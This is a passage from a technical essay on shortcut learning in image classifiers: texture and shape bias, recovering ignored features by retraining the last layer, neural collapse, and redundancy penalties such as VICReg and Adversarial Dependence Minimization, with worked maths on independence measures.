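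Hermann and colleagues used the neural tangent kernel to derive a formula for which feature a network with one layer of rectified linear units prefers. It predicts that the network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product $\alpha_i\mu_i$. A predictivity of 90% corresponds to $\mu = 1.28$ and one of 85% to $\mu = 1.04$, so the less predictive feature should win once its size $\alpha$ is 1.24 times the other's. The formula gives only which feature is preferred, not how strongly. Its derivation assumes little scatter within each class and approximates the kernel. The difference between the features appears only at ninth order in small changes of their size, so the effect may be slight.

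In images, the area a feature covers has a similar effect. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square whose colours each gave evidence about the class. A ResNet-18 relied more on the larger object's colour, and at a size ratio of four it did so even when that colour was less predictive. They also tested Waterbirds, a dataset of land birds and water birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on birds against mismatched backgrounds fell much faster than it would for an optimal classifier. Enlarging the bird, deleting patches of background or removing the background's colour reduced the problem.

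Outside such designs, a shortcut's availability is harder to separate from its correlation with the true label. Lim and colleagues computed a measure of availability from training examples and found that it rose with this correlation.

### Texture or shape

The best-known claim about which features networks use in ordinary photographs comes from *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues, 2019). CNNs are convolutional neural networks, and ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs. The experiments used software that repaints one image in the style of another, producing, for example, a cat with an elephant's skin. People mostly named the shape in these images, while networks mostly named the texture. A network's shape bias is the number of its answers that match the shape, divided by the number that match either the shape or the texture.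 *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) reports a shape bias of 21.4% for a standard ResNet-50.

Recent work has cast doubt on the test. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) object in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that the repainting also carries over colours and pieces of outline, and that it fills the background with the texture, so the texture covers more of the image than the shape. Participants in the original study answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have steered them towards shape. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) shows test images in which outlines of the second object are visible in the supposed texture. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025), masking the texture outside the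 object raised shape-bias scores, although the shape information had not changed.

Burgert and colleagues weakened one kind of information in the images at a time and measured how much of its accuracy a network kept. A ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80% when a smoothing filter reduced the texture. When they cut the images into a grid and shuffled the pieces, it kept 83% with a 3×3 grid but only 28% with a 6×6 grid. People kept 98% with the filter, 97% with the 3×3 grid and 76% with the 6×6 grid. Burgert and colleagues conclude that these networks depend mainly on local shape. With a modern training recipe, the same architecture kept 62% with the 6×6 grid.

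This comparison also has a weakness, because the test removes more shape than texture. By Burgert and colleagues' measurements, the smoothing filter left about half of the texture, while a 6×6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. The test therefore cannot settle which of the two matters more. The improvement with modern training is clearer, and it is evidence against the view that a preference for texture is built into convolutional networks.

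Kirichenko and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 that had been trained on both ordinary and restyled photographs and then further on ordinary ones. Its shape bias was 20.5%, about the same as the standard network's, but it did better on every test set they tried. Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues had found that it also transferred better to outlining objects. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that its encoder had learned better shape features but its head still gave more weight to texture.

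### Reading out the ignored features

If an ignored feature cannot be decoded from the embedding with a readout, the encoder may never have computed that feature, or training may have removed it. Comparing the trained network with an untrained one helps to distinguish these cases.

Hermann and Lampinen made both measurements with their images of coloured, textured shapes. A linear readout from the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet, an early convolutional network, identified colour perfectly. It was less accurate for shape and least accurate for texture, but well above chance for both. Hermann and Lampinen then trained networks to classify one of the three features while the other two varied independently of the label. The trained feature became easier to read out, unless its readout was already perfect. The other two became harder to read out than in the untrained network,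 but stayed above chance.

When two features each predicted the label perfectly, the networks favoured colour over shape and shape over texture, the same order as in the untrained network. Training also removed part of a feature that could have solved the whole task. In an AlexNet trained with colour and shape as equivalent cues, shape was harder to read than in an untrained AlexNet at two of the three layers examined.

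In a second experiment, the network never computed one of the two features in its inputs. Each input was a list of 32 zeros and ones, with an easy feature in one half and a difficult one in the other. A single linear layer can extract the easy feature, while the difficult one requires an exclusive-or, a rule that depends on a combination of inputs rather than any one alone. The difficult feature agreed with the label 90% of the time, but the network relied on the easy one instead once that agreed 80% of the time.

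Readouts could recover the difficult feature only when the network was using it, and nonlinear readouts did little better than linear ones. But readouts could still recover the value of a single input about 80% of the time, even for inputs in the half that had nothing to do with the label. The network had kept much of the information needed to compute the feature without combining it.

Experiments with joined digits and photographs give similar results. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) extended that setup to ten classes, pairing each digit with one CIFAR-10 category. It reports some evidence that training made the network lose the random features it began with, except those useful for recognising the digits.

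### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko and colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion with a different method, which they call deep feature reweighting. They trained a network in the usual way, then kept the encoder fixed and replaced the head with one trained on a small dataset in which the shortcut no longer predicted the label. If the new head performs well, the encoder must already have held the better feature.

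On Waterbirds, where 95% of the training birds appear against the matching background, they reported accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. The original ResNet-50 had 74.9% accuracy on that group, and replacing its head raised this to 92.9%. Average accuracy, weighted by how common each group was in training, fell from 98.1% to 94.2% because the new head relied less on the background, which usually matches the bird. The best competing method in their comparison, which used group labels to train the whole network, reached 91.4% on the worst group.

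They also trained a network on a version of Waterbirds in which every background matched the bird. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4%. When they replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey, the same network, with its original head, reached 94%. It had recognised the birds almost as well as a network trained on balanced data, but the backgrounds had more influence on its predictions.

These networks had already been trained on ImageNet, which contains many birds, so their encoders could probably extract many bird features before any training on Waterbirds. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained a ResNet-20 from scratch on images made by stacking one picture on top of another. The top half was always a 0 or a 1. The bottom half, which always determined the label, was a 7 or a 9, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck.

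When the two halves were perfectly correlated, worst-group accuracy was 0% on all three datasets, so the head followed only the top half. New readouts still recovered the bottom half with high accuracy for the digits and clothes, but not for the cars and trucks, the pair that Shah and colleagues had used. When the top half was wrong in 1% or 5% of training images, readouts recovered the bottom half almost as well as networks trained on it alone, even for cars and trucks.

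This agrees with Shah and colleagues' result and narrows it. Their test showed only that the head's answers did not depend on the photograph, and they used only data in which the shortcut had no exceptions. Hermann and Lampinen's results are also compatible, because a feature can be less readable than in an untrained network and still be readable enough for a new head. Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that the ignored feature stays readable if the shortcut has exceptions, or if the two features differ less in difficulty than digits and vehicles do.

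### Which neurons the new head uses

A new head might succeed by cutting off the neurons that detect the shortcut. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025) tested this in *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, using Waterbirds and photographs of skin lesions. In the lesion data, a coloured calibration patch appears next to almost half of the benign lesions and none of the malignant ones. For each dimension of the embedding, they made a heat map of the image regions that influence it. They scored the dimension by the share of its most influential region that falls on the patch or, in Waterbirds, on the background.

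In a ResNet-18 trained on the lesions, the scores ranged from 0 to 0.8. Some dimensions responded mainly to the patch and others mainly to the lesion, while many in between responded to either, depending on the image. Disconnecting the dimensions with scores above 0.7 raised worst-group accuracy only from 37% to 40%, whereas training a new head on balanced data raised it to 71%. The new head used only 20% of the old connections, but the dimensions it used had almost the same average score as before, 0.39 instead of 0.40.

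The vision transformer had no clear set of patch detectors, yet a new head helped it even more, raising worst-group accuracy from 16% to 76%. The improvement must come largely from new combinations of dimensions that still respond to the shortcut. In trained networks, features such as colour and shape often share dimensions instead of each having its own.

Le and colleagues also applied a method that prunes connections throughout the ResNet-18. It cut the average score from 0.40 to 0.18, so the embedding depended much less on the patch. Worst-group accuracy rose to 73%, compared with 71% from a new head alone, so for this dataset at least, reducing the encoder's dependence on the patch added little. However, the scores measure only where in an image a neuron responds, and each is an average over 50 images, so they are a rough guide to what the neuron encodes.

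### Neural collapse

Training usually continues after the network has classified every training image correctly. Papyan, Han and Donoho described what then happens to the embedding in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse During the Terminal Phase of Deep Learning Training*, published in 2020. The embeddings of each class draw together until they almost coincide with their mean. If $z_i$ is the embedding of image $i$, $\bar z_k$ the mean of class $k$ and $\bar z$ the mean over all $K$ classes, then

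$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert z_i - \bar z_{y_i}\rVert^2 \to 0, \qquad \cos\left(\bar z_k - \bar z,\ \bar z_l - \bar z\right) \to -\frac{1}{K-1} \quad (k \neq l),$$

where the first quantity is relative to the distance between the class means. The means become equally far from the centre and spread out as evenly as possible. For three classes they form an equilateral triangle. The head's weights line up with the same directions.

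This is partly because, for a fixed linear head, cross-entropy is a convex function of the embedding, so the loss at the mean of several embeddings is never higher than their average loss. Moving the embeddings of all images in a class to their mean therefore lowers the average loss or leaves it unchanged. It stays unchanged if the embeddings differ only in directions that do not affect the differences between class scores. Cross-entropy does not penalise variation in those directions, though weight decay tends to shrink it.

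Complete collapse would remove every label-independent attribute from the embedding. If all red squares have the same embedding, no readout can tell where in the picture a square was. Complete collapse would also remove partly discriminative features, such as a dark background, because these vary within a class. Real networks don't collapse completely, and a readout can amplify the small differences that remain, which is presumably why Hermann and Lampinen could still decode label-independent features with above-chance accuracy.

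In the coloured-shapes data, an embedding can be fully collapsed on the training images whether or not the encoder uses shape. Every training image of a class has the same shape, so a fully collapsed embedding separates squares from triangles on these images whether the encoder uses colour, shape or both. The training data does not include the red triangle. An encoder that uses only colour places it with the red squares, while one that also uses shape may place it elsewhere. Testing a readout can therefore distinguish these two encoders only if the test includes new combinations of colour and shape.

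Collapse also supports the premise that embeddings are redundant. The means of $K$ classes vary in only $K-1$ directions, so when three classes have collapsed, a 512-dimensional embedding contains two independent numbers, which determine the values of all 512 dimensions.

Baena, Drumetz and Gripon (2022), in *Preserving Fine-Grain Feature Information in Classification via Entropic Regularization*, tracked this kind of information loss during training. They trained a network to tell whether a person was older or younger than 36, and after each pass through the data they tried to recover the person's exact age from the embedding. The age error at first fell along with the classification error. It soon reached a minimum and then rose considerably as the network lost detail about age that it had picked up earlier, while classification stayed equally good. Adding a term that rewarded varied embeddings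 lowered the age error and kept it low as training went on.

### Where the fault lies

From these results, we can roughly predict when an ignored feature will stay in the embedding. Exceptions to the shortcut help most, because their gradients stay large. The network can either memorise the exceptions, as it did in Puli and colleagues' data, or learn the second feature, as it did on the joined images with 1% exceptions. Pretraining also helps, because the encoder already has the feature when the shortcut becomes available. A feature that even an untrained network passes on, such as colour, tends to survive in part.

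A feature other than the shortcut is most likely to be missing from the embedding when the shortcut has no exceptions and the feature takes much more computation to extract, as with the vehicles. Detail that varies within a class may be present early in training and fade if training continues for long, as exact age did. The coloured shapes fall between these cases. Colour always predicts the class, which makes the network less likely to keep shape, but a simple shape is far easier to recognise than a truck. Hermann and Lampinen's networks, trained on similar images, kept some shape information and lost some.

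A redundancy penalty depends only on the embedding, so it does not directly affect the head's weights. If the encoder already outputs a number for "triangle" that the head does not use, the problem is in the head, which needs training examples where colour and shape disagree. On the available images, the triangle number equals one minus the number for red, so the penalty would, if anything, push the encoder to drop the triangle number.

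Last-layer retraining supplies the missing examples, but someone has to collect them and decide which feature should count. It is also limited to the features the encoder already represents. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a new head for an ImageNet network on restyled photographs, in which texture is no longer informative. The network's shape bias rose from 21.4% to 34.0%, while a ResNet-50 trained entirely on such images reached 81.4%. In this test, therefore, the preference for texture came partly from the head but more from the encoder, which a penalty on the embedding could at least affect.

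## What redundancy penalties measure

A redundancy penalty can affect an encoder only through the kind of dependence it measures. Two dimensions are independent if knowing the value of one gives no information about the other. Testing this fully would require comparing whole probability distributions, so most penalties use an easier test. An embedding can pass that test while its dimensions still share information.

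### From zero correlation to mutual independence

Correlation measures how closely a straight line describes the relation between two variables. Suppose $x_1$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1, and $x_2 = x_1^2$. Then $x_1$ determines $x_2$ exactly, but their correlation is zero, because $x_2$ falls as $x_1$ rises from −1 to 0, then rises by the same amount as $x_1$ goes from 0 to 1. De Plaen and colleagues use this example to argue that uncorrelated dimensions can still be redundant.

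Mean independence is a stronger condition than zero correlation. A variable is mean independent of another if its average stays the same whatever value the other takes. The squared variable fails this test, since its average given $x_1$ is $x_1^2$. In an example from De Plaen and colleagues that passes, $x_1$ is drawn uniformly between 1 and 2, and $x_2$ is then drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $x_1$. The average of $x_2$ is always 0, but $x_2$ still depends on $x_1$, because it tends to fall further from 0 when $x_1$ is larger.

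In their example, however, the dependence goes undetected in only one direction. The average of $x_1$ is about 1.44 when $x_2$ is 0 and about 1.74 when $x_2$ is 4, so a method that predicts each variable from the other would detect it. In a different example, the dependence goes undetected in both directions. Let $x_1$ be −2, −1, 1 or 2 with equal probability, and let $x_2$ have the same absolute value as $x_1$ but an independent random sign. Each variable then averages 0 whatever the value of the other, even though the two are dependent.

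Pairwise independence rules out all of these cases because it requires every pair of variables to be fully independent, but it still allows dependence among three or more. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and let $x_3$ be the fractional part of their sum, so that 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3. Knowing either $x_1$ or $x_2$ alone leaves every value of $x_3$ equally likely, but knowing both determines $x_3$ exactly.

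Mutual independence excludes this case too. It requires the joint distribution of all the variables to equal the product of their separate distributions. For an embedding, this is equivalent to each dimension $z_i$ being independent of $z_{-i}$, all the other dimensions taken together.

These examples show that a test can be too weak because it covers only simple relations or only pairs. Pairwise independence does not even imply mean independence from all the other variables together, since $x_1$ and $x_2$ jointly predict $x_3$ without error in the fractional-part example. The random-sign example shows that mean independence from all the other variables does not imply pairwise independence either.

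### Measures that are zero only under independence

One way to cover every kind of relation is to transform the variables before correlating them. The maximal correlation is the highest correlation that any pair of transformations can produce:

$$\mathrm{mCor}(u, v) = \sup_{\psi,\,\phi}\ \mathrm{Cor}\big(\psi(u), \phi(v)\big),$$

where $\psi$ and $\phi$ range over all non-constant functions with finite variance. In the random-sign example, squaring both variables makes them identical, so the maximal correlation is 1. It is zero only if $u$ and $v$ are independent. No one can search all functions directly, but neural networks can approximate the search, and ADM uses them for this purpose.

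Distance correlation (dCor) needs no search. Székely, Rizzo and Bakirov (2007), in *Measuring and testing dependence by correlation of distances*, defined it through the distances between observations. For $n$ observations of $X$ and $Y$, let $a_{kl}$ be the distance between observations $k$ and $l$ of $X$. Subtracting the averages of row $k$ and column $l$ from $a_{kl}$, and adding back the overall average, gives a centred distance $A_{kl}$. The same steps for $Y$ give $B_{kl}$. Then

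$$\mathcal V_n^2(X,Y) = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{k,l} A_{kl}B_{kl}, \qquad \mathrm{dCor}_n^2(X,Y) = \frac{\mathcal V_n^2(X,Y)}{\sqrt{\mathcal V_n^2(X,X)\,\mathcal V_n^2(Y,Y)}} .$$

The three observations (−1, 1), (0, 0) and (1, 1) follow the rule $x_2 = x_1^2$ and have zero covariance. With $X = x_1$ and $Y = x_2$, their centred distances give a squared distance covariance $\mathcal V_n^2(X,Y)$ of 8/81 and squared distance variances of 40/81 for $X$ and 16/81 for $Y$. The squared distance correlation is therefore $8/\sqrt{640}$, about 0.32, and the distance correlation is about 0.56.

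Székely and colleagues proved that, for variables with finite means, the underlying distance correlation lies between 0 and 1 and is zero only when the variables are independent. $X$ and $Y$ can also be vectors of different lengths, so one can compare a single dimension with all the others together, which also detects dependence of the fractional-part kind. De Plaen and colleagues use this comparison to check their embeddings. They report the distance correlation unsquared in some experiments and squared in others, where a value of 0.2 would become 0.04.

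Distance correlation can also be used as a penalty. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) describes methods that minimise it between two parts of an embedding, one for the diagnosis and one for a confounding factor. These methods require knowing the confounder in advance, and they do not make the dimensions within either part independent.

*Beyond Pairwise Correlations* (Zollikofer, Egressy and colleagues, 2024) measures redundancy by how well each dimension can be predicted from the rest. It scales every dimension to unit variance, finds the smallest mean squared error in predicting each one, and subtracts the average of these errors from one. The result is 0 if the predictions are no better than always guessing the mean, and 1 if they are perfect. One version uses linear predictors and another uses small neural networks.

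The average covariance over all pairs of dimensions can be misleading. Suppose an embedding has 100 independent dimensions with unit variance and a 101st equal to their sum divided by 10. The 101st has a covariance of 0.1 with each of the others, and the average over all pairs is about 0.002. But any dimension can be computed exactly from the other 100, so the linear measure is 1. The sum of the squared covariances is less misleading. If each pair is counted in both orders, the sum is 2, the same as for an embedding in which one dimension exactly copies another and the rest are uncorrelated.

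### Covariance penalties

The most common redundancy penalties use only covariance. For a batch of $n$ embeddings with $d$ dimensions, Bardes, Ponce and LeCun (2021), in *VICReg*, compute the covariance $C_{jk}$ of each pair of dimensions and the penalty $c$:

$$C_{jk} = \sum_{i}\frac{(z_{ij}-m_j)(z_{ik}-m_k)}{n-1}, \qquad c = \frac1d\sum_{j\neq k} C_{jk}^2 ,$$

where $z_{ij}$ is the value of dimension $j$ for image $i$ and $m_j$ is that dimension's average over the batch. The penalty leaves out the diagonal of the covariance matrix, which contains the variances.

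If a batch has two red squares, one green triangle and one blue triangle, and the embedding has one dimension for "red" and one for "triangle", the four embeddings are (1, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 1). Both dimensions average 0.5, and their covariance is $4 \times (-0.25)/3 = -1/3$. The penalty is $\tfrac12 \times 2 \times \tfrac19$, about 0.11. For a batch with embeddings (−1, 1), (0, 0) and (1, 1), the penalty is zero, although the first dimension determines the second.

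An encoder can also lower this penalty without removing any redundancy. If it divides both numbers in the coloured-shapes embedding by 10, the covariance shrinks by a factor of 100 and the penalty by a factor of 10,000. The head can then multiply its weights by 10, which leaves every class score unchanged. Redundancy penalties therefore need something that fixes the scale of the dimensions.

Bardes and colleagues add a variance term:

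$$v = \frac1d\sum_{j=1}^{d}\max\!\left(0,\ \gamma - \sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(z^{j})+\epsilon}\right),$$

where $z^j$ is the list of values that dimension $j$ takes in the batch, $\gamma$ is a target standard deviation, set to 1, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant for numerical stability. In the coloured-shapes batch, both standard deviations are 0.58, so $v$ is about 0.42. Dividing the numbers by 10 raises it to 0.94. The term uses the standard deviation rather than the variance because the gradient of the variance almost vanishes when the values are nearly equal, just when a strong push is needed.

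An alternative is to standardise each dimension, by subtracting its batch average and dividing by its standard deviation, before computing the penalty. Shrinking a dimension then has no effect on the penalty, because the standardisation undoes the shrinking.

### Where three covariance penalties act

Cogswell, Ahmed and colleagues (2015), in *Reducing Overfitting in Deep Networks by Decorrelating Representations*, added a covariance penalty called DeCov to ordinary supervised classifiers. The penalty is half the sum of the squared off-diagonal covariances, and is usually applied to the fully connected hidden layers near the end of the network. DeCov has no variance term, and they acknowledge that setting all of a layer's weights to zero would minimise it. The classification loss prevents this because the network still has to tell the classes apart, but it does not rule out the rescaling described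 above.

Barlow Twins and VICReg are self-supervised methods, which train an encoder without labels. Both make two distorted versions of each image, for example by cropping it and altering its colours, and train the network to produce similar outputs for the two versions. The network could do this by producing the same output for every image, a failure known as collapse, which the redundancy penalties help to prevent.

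Zbontar, Jing and colleagues (2021), in *Barlow Twins*, compute the correlation $C_{jk}$ between dimension $j$ for one version of the images and dimension $k$ for the other. They minimise

$$\sum_j (1-C_{jj})^2 + \lambda\sum_{j\neq k} C_{jk}^2 .$$

The first term makes each dimension agree across the two versions, and the second removes correlation between different dimensions. The entries of $C$ are correlations, so computing them already standardises each dimension. Removing both this standardisation and the normalisation in the hidden layers cut a linear readout's accuracy on ImageNet from 71.4% to 53.4%. Removing only the hidden-layer normalisation cut it to 71.2%, so standardisation accounts for most of the difference.

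VICReg applies its variance and covariance terms separately to each of the two versions of an image, and a third term reduces the distance between their outputs. Without the variance term, the network produced the same vector for every image. Removing only the covariance term, which decorrelates the embedding dimensions, lowered a linear readout's ImageNet accuracy from 68.6% to 57.5%.

During training, both methods pass the encoder's output through extra layers and apply the penalty to the 8,192 numbers those layers produce. Users discard these layers, called the projector (or expander, in VICReg), after training. Bardes and colleagues argue that because the expander is nonlinear, decorrelating its outputs reduces both linear and nonlinear dependence in the encoder's output. They observed that it at least lowers correlation in the encoder's output.

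Decorrelating embedding dimensions may leave some nonlinear dependence between them. *Rectified LpJEPA* (2026) compared self-supervised methods using the Hilbert–Schmidt Independence Criterion, which captures nonlinear as well as linear relations between pairs of variables. VICReg retained more dependence than the paper's proposed method. Contrastive methods, which push the outputs for different images apart, also showed low dependence, so redundancy can be reduced without explicit decorrelation.

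### Predictability minimization

Schmidhuber (1992) proposed an earlier way to remove nonlinear redundancy in *Learning Factorial Codes by Predictability Minimization*. Each output unit of the encoder has its own predictor, a small network that estimates the unit's value from all the other units. The predictors are trained to lower the squared prediction error, while the encoder is trained to raise it. If the encoder succeeds, the best prediction for each unit is a constant.

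The predictors can detect relations that pairwise measures miss. In Schmidhuber's example, one unit is 1 exactly when only one of two other units is 1. A predictor with hidden units can detect this exclusive-or relation but a linear one cannot, so training against a linear predictor does not push the encoder to remove it.

Schmidhuber aimed for units that output 0 or 1. The average of such a unit is the probability that it equals 1, which fixes its whole distribution. So if its average is the same whatever the other units output, the unit is independent of them. Schmidhuber notes that this does not hold for real-valued units, where an average that doesn't depend on the other units guarantees only mean independence. The embeddings of modern classifiers are real-valued.

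The paper describes other problems that also affect later methods. Units can be unpredictable without describing the input, so Schmidhuber's general scheme can include a second network that reconstructs the input from the code. Any units the code doesn't need can satisfy the independence condition by staying constant. Gradient-based training can also get stuck in local optima, and updating the encoder and predictors at the same time can make it unstable.

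The encoder and predictor play a minimax game, in which one minimises the quantity the other maximises. In *Generative Adversarial Networks are Special Cases of Artificial Curiosity (1990)* (2019), Schmidhuber relates this game to generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces artificial data and another learns to tell them from real data.

Brakel and Bengio (2017), in *Learning Independent Features with Adversarial Nets for Non-linear ICA*, adapted generative adversarial networks to remove dependence between embedding dimensions. They shuffled each dimension separately across a batch of images, which breaks any relation between dimensions but keeps the values of each one. They then trained a discriminator network to tell shuffled embeddings from real ones, and trained the encoder to make the two indistinguishable. In principle, this can remove every kind of dependence, including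 the kind in the fractional-part example. De Plaen and colleagues describe the method as unstable and say it needs careful tuning.

*NashAE*, by Yeats, Liu and colleagues, returned to one predictor per dimension and applied it to an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. It trained the encoder to minimise the covariance between each dimension and its prediction, which proved more stable than maximising the prediction error. On photographs of faces, an autoencoder without the penalty used all 32 dimensions, and the average $R^2$ between dimensions and their predictions was 0.52. Two increasing penalty weights lowered this to 0.09 and then 0.04, partly by switching dimensions off, which left 28 and then 22 in use.

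Zollikofer and colleagues applied the idea to self-supervised learning, using a single network to predict a randomly hidden half of the dimensions from the other half. Removing this extra redundancy did not improve performance on later tasks. Like predictability minimization and NashAE, their method predicts the dimensions themselves, so even perfect predictors would enforce only mean independence.

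### How ADM works

Adversarial Dependence Minimization also predicts a transformed version of each dimension. It uses a single encoder, plus two small networks for each of the $d$ dimensions. For dimension $i$, a probe network $\psi_i$ maps the value $z_i$ to another number, and a dependency predictor $\phi_i$ estimates that number from all the other dimensions, $z_{-i}$.

In the random-sign example, a predictor without the probe can do no better than guess 0 for $x_2$, because the sign of $x_2$ is random. But if the probe outputs $x_2^2$, the predictor can compute that output exactly by squaring $x_1$.

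The probes and predictors cooperate to make the prediction error small, and the encoder works against them. With $\theta$ standing for the encoder's weights, the objective is

$$\max_{\theta}\ \min_{\phi,\,\psi}\ \mathbb E\left[\frac1d\sum_{i=1}^{d}\big(\psi_i(z_i)-\phi_i(z_{-i})\big)^2\right].$$

Without further restrictions, each probe could output the same number for every image, and its predictor would match it perfectly. De Plaen and colleagues therefore standardise the probe outputs over each batch to mean 0 and variance 1. Always predicting 0 then gives an average error of 1. If the best possible predictor has a lower error, the other dimensions carry information about $z_i$.

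Training alternates between the two sides:

1. The encoder, held fixed, computes embeddings for a batch of images, and each dimension is standardised.
2. The probes and predictors take a gradient step that lowers the average prediction error. They repeat this on new batches, for $k$ steps in total.
3. The probes and predictors are held fixed while the encoder takes one step that raises the error on another batch.

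When ADM is used alongside another task, the encoder's step also lowers that task's loss. In the earlier notation, the redundancy penalty $R$ is one minus the average prediction error, and $\lambda$ sets its weight relative to the cross-entropy.

Because of standardisation, the penalty does not depend on the scale of the dimensions, so the encoder's raw outputs could become tiny and cause numerical errors. De Plaen and colleagues prevent this with a variance term like the one in VICReg, which keeps each dimension's spread from falling much below 1. The default predictor has 32 hidden units and the default probe has 16. All the predictors run together as one large network, with a fixed mask that stops each predictor from receiving the dimension it has to predict.

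### Why the optimum is independence

De Plaen and colleagues prove that ADM's objective reaches its optimum if and only if the dimensions are mutually independent. The proof first fixes the encoder and the probes. The predictor with the lowest squared error is then the conditional average, $\phi_i^* = \mathbb E[\psi_i(z_i)\mid z_{-i}]$. Since the probe output has variance 1, the remaining error is

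$$1 - \mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb E[\psi_i(z_i)\mid z_{-i}]\big),$$

which is the share of the variance that the other dimensions cannot explain.

The next step chooses the best probe, the one that makes the explained share as large as possible. By a theorem that the mathematician Alfréd Rényi published in 1959, the largest possible share is the squared maximal correlation between $z_i$ and $z_{-i}$. The game between the three kinds of network therefore reduces to a problem for the encoder alone:

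$$\max_\theta\ \frac1d\sum_{i=1}^{d}\Big(1-\mathrm{mCor}^2(z_i, z_{-i})\Big).$$

This expression reaches its highest value, 1, only when every maximal correlation is zero. Each dimension is then independent of all the others together, so the dimensions are mutually independent.

The proof assumes that the probes and predictors can represent any function with finite variance and that they reach their best solution for every encoder. The encoder must also reach the global optimum, and it can attain the value of 1 only if it can produce independent dimensions. Real training uses small networks and a limited number of gradient steps, so none of these conditions is guaranteed.

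The theorem also covers only the redundancy penalty. When the encoder minimises cross-entropy as well, the combined optimum may leave some dependence if removing it would raise the cross-entropy by more than it lowers the penalty. The looser variant for classifiers allows some dependence by design. De Plaen and colleagues' ImageNet experiment uses no probes, so even the ideal version of the method would guarantee only mean independence there.

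### The TinyImageNet test

De Plaen and colleagues tested how close training comes to the theoretical optimum by training a ResNet-18 on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, for 100 passes through the data. They updated the probes and predictors 16 times for each encoder update. They trained a second network with a linear penalty instead, the average squared correlation between dimensions.

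ADM's average prediction error converged to 1, the value the theorem gives for independent dimensions. This alone is weak evidence of independence, because predictors too weak to find the remaining dependence would also end with an error of about 1. De Plaen and colleagues therefore measured the distance correlation between each of the first 64 dimensions and the rest of the embedding on validation images. It fell during training with both penalties and ended much lower with ADM. Distance correlation does not rely on the trained predictors, so this is good evidence that ADM removed dependence that the linear penalty left behind.

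They then varied the predictors, and measured what remained on 5,000 validation images:

| Layers in each predictor | Hidden units | Distance correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.035 |
| 2 | 8 | 0.029 |
| 2 | 16 | 0.028 |
| 2 | 32 | 0.019 |
| 2 | 64 | 0.015 |
| 2 | 128 | 0.015 |
| 3 | 32 | 0.026 |

Wider predictors left less dependence, which is consistent with limited capacity explaining part of the gap between theory and practice. Four hidden units were enough to make the dependence low, and going from 64 to 128 reduced it negligibly. Adding a third layer increased the dependence, although it should let the predictors represent more. De Plaen and colleagues suggest that deeper predictors are harder to train, which would make optimisation the limiting factor here.

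### What independence leaves open

The theorem and the TinyImageNet test concern how the dimensions relate to each other, not what they encode. Brakel and Bengio point out that independent outputs need not be informative about the input, so they too trained a second network to reconstruct the input. When Zbontar and colleagues removed the term that makes the embeddings of two versions of an image agree and kept only the redundancy term, a linear readout scored 0.1% on ImageNet, the same as guessing among 1,000 classes.

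Independent dimensions need not correspond to recognisable properties, even when they are informative. Suppose an image has two independent properties, $u$ and $v$, both with a standard normal distribution. An encoder could output $u$ and $v$, or $(u+v)/\sqrt2$ and $(u-v)/\sqrt2$. Each dimension in the second pair mixes the two properties, but the two dimensions are still independent, so ADM's penalty is equally low for both pairs.

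In a classifier, the cross-entropy loss makes the encoder keep enough information to separate the classes. Schmidhuber's surplus units could be constant, but ADM's variance term forces the remaining dimensions to vary with something in the image. The theorem does not determine whether that is shape, position or pixel noise.

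## Whether independent dimensions must include the ignored feature

The proposal assumes that an encoder will start using features it previously ignored if its dimensions are less redundant. We can check this assumption exactly with the coloured shapes, because three probabilities describe how colour, shape and class are related in the training data. Suppose the three classes are equally common and the encoder already outputs one number for colour. A second dimension could then encode shape or something else.

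### How much colour and shape share

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Each colour has a probability of one third, while squares make up one third of the images and triangles two thirds:

$$H(\text{colour}) = \log_2 3 \approx 1.585, \qquad H(\text{shape}) = \tfrac13\log_2 3 + \tfrac23\log_2\tfrac32 \approx 0.918 .$$

The mutual information $I(A;B)$ is the amount by which knowing $A$ reduces the entropy of $B$, and it is zero only if the two are independent. Knowing the colour removes all uncertainty about the shape, so their mutual information is the full entropy of the shape, 0.918 bits.

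With ideal auxiliary networks, the ADM penalty is the average squared maximal correlation between each dimension and the rest. A probe can turn the colour dimension into 1 for red and 0 otherwise, and the shape dimension into 1 for squares and 0 for triangles. The two results agree on every training image, so the maximal correlation and the penalty are both 1, the worst possible value. If the second dimension encodes position instead, the penalty is 0. If it encodes the dark background from the opening section, which appears behind 80% of red squares and 30% of triangles, the penalty is between 0 and 1.

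| Second dimension, alongside colour | Bits shared with colour | Ideal ADM penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.918 | 1 |
| Dark background | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Position | 0 | 0 |

The more a second feature reveals about the class, the more encoding it adds to the redundancy penalty. Encoding it doesn't reduce the cross-entropy enough to make up for this, because the head needs only one colour dimension. Suppose that dimension, $z$, is −1 for red, 0 for green and 1 for blue, and the head gives the three classes the scores $-10z$, 5 and $10z$. The correct class always scores at least 5 more than the others, and larger weights bring the loss as close to zero as desired. An encoder that outputs $z$ and the object's position can therefore minimise both terms of the objective without encoding shape.

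The conflict also follows from a limit on the whole embedding. If the dimensions are mutually independent, the information each carries separately about the class adds up to at most the entropy of the class, here 1.585 bits. A dimension that fully identifies the colour already carries all 1.585 bits, so no other dimension can carry any information about the class on its own.

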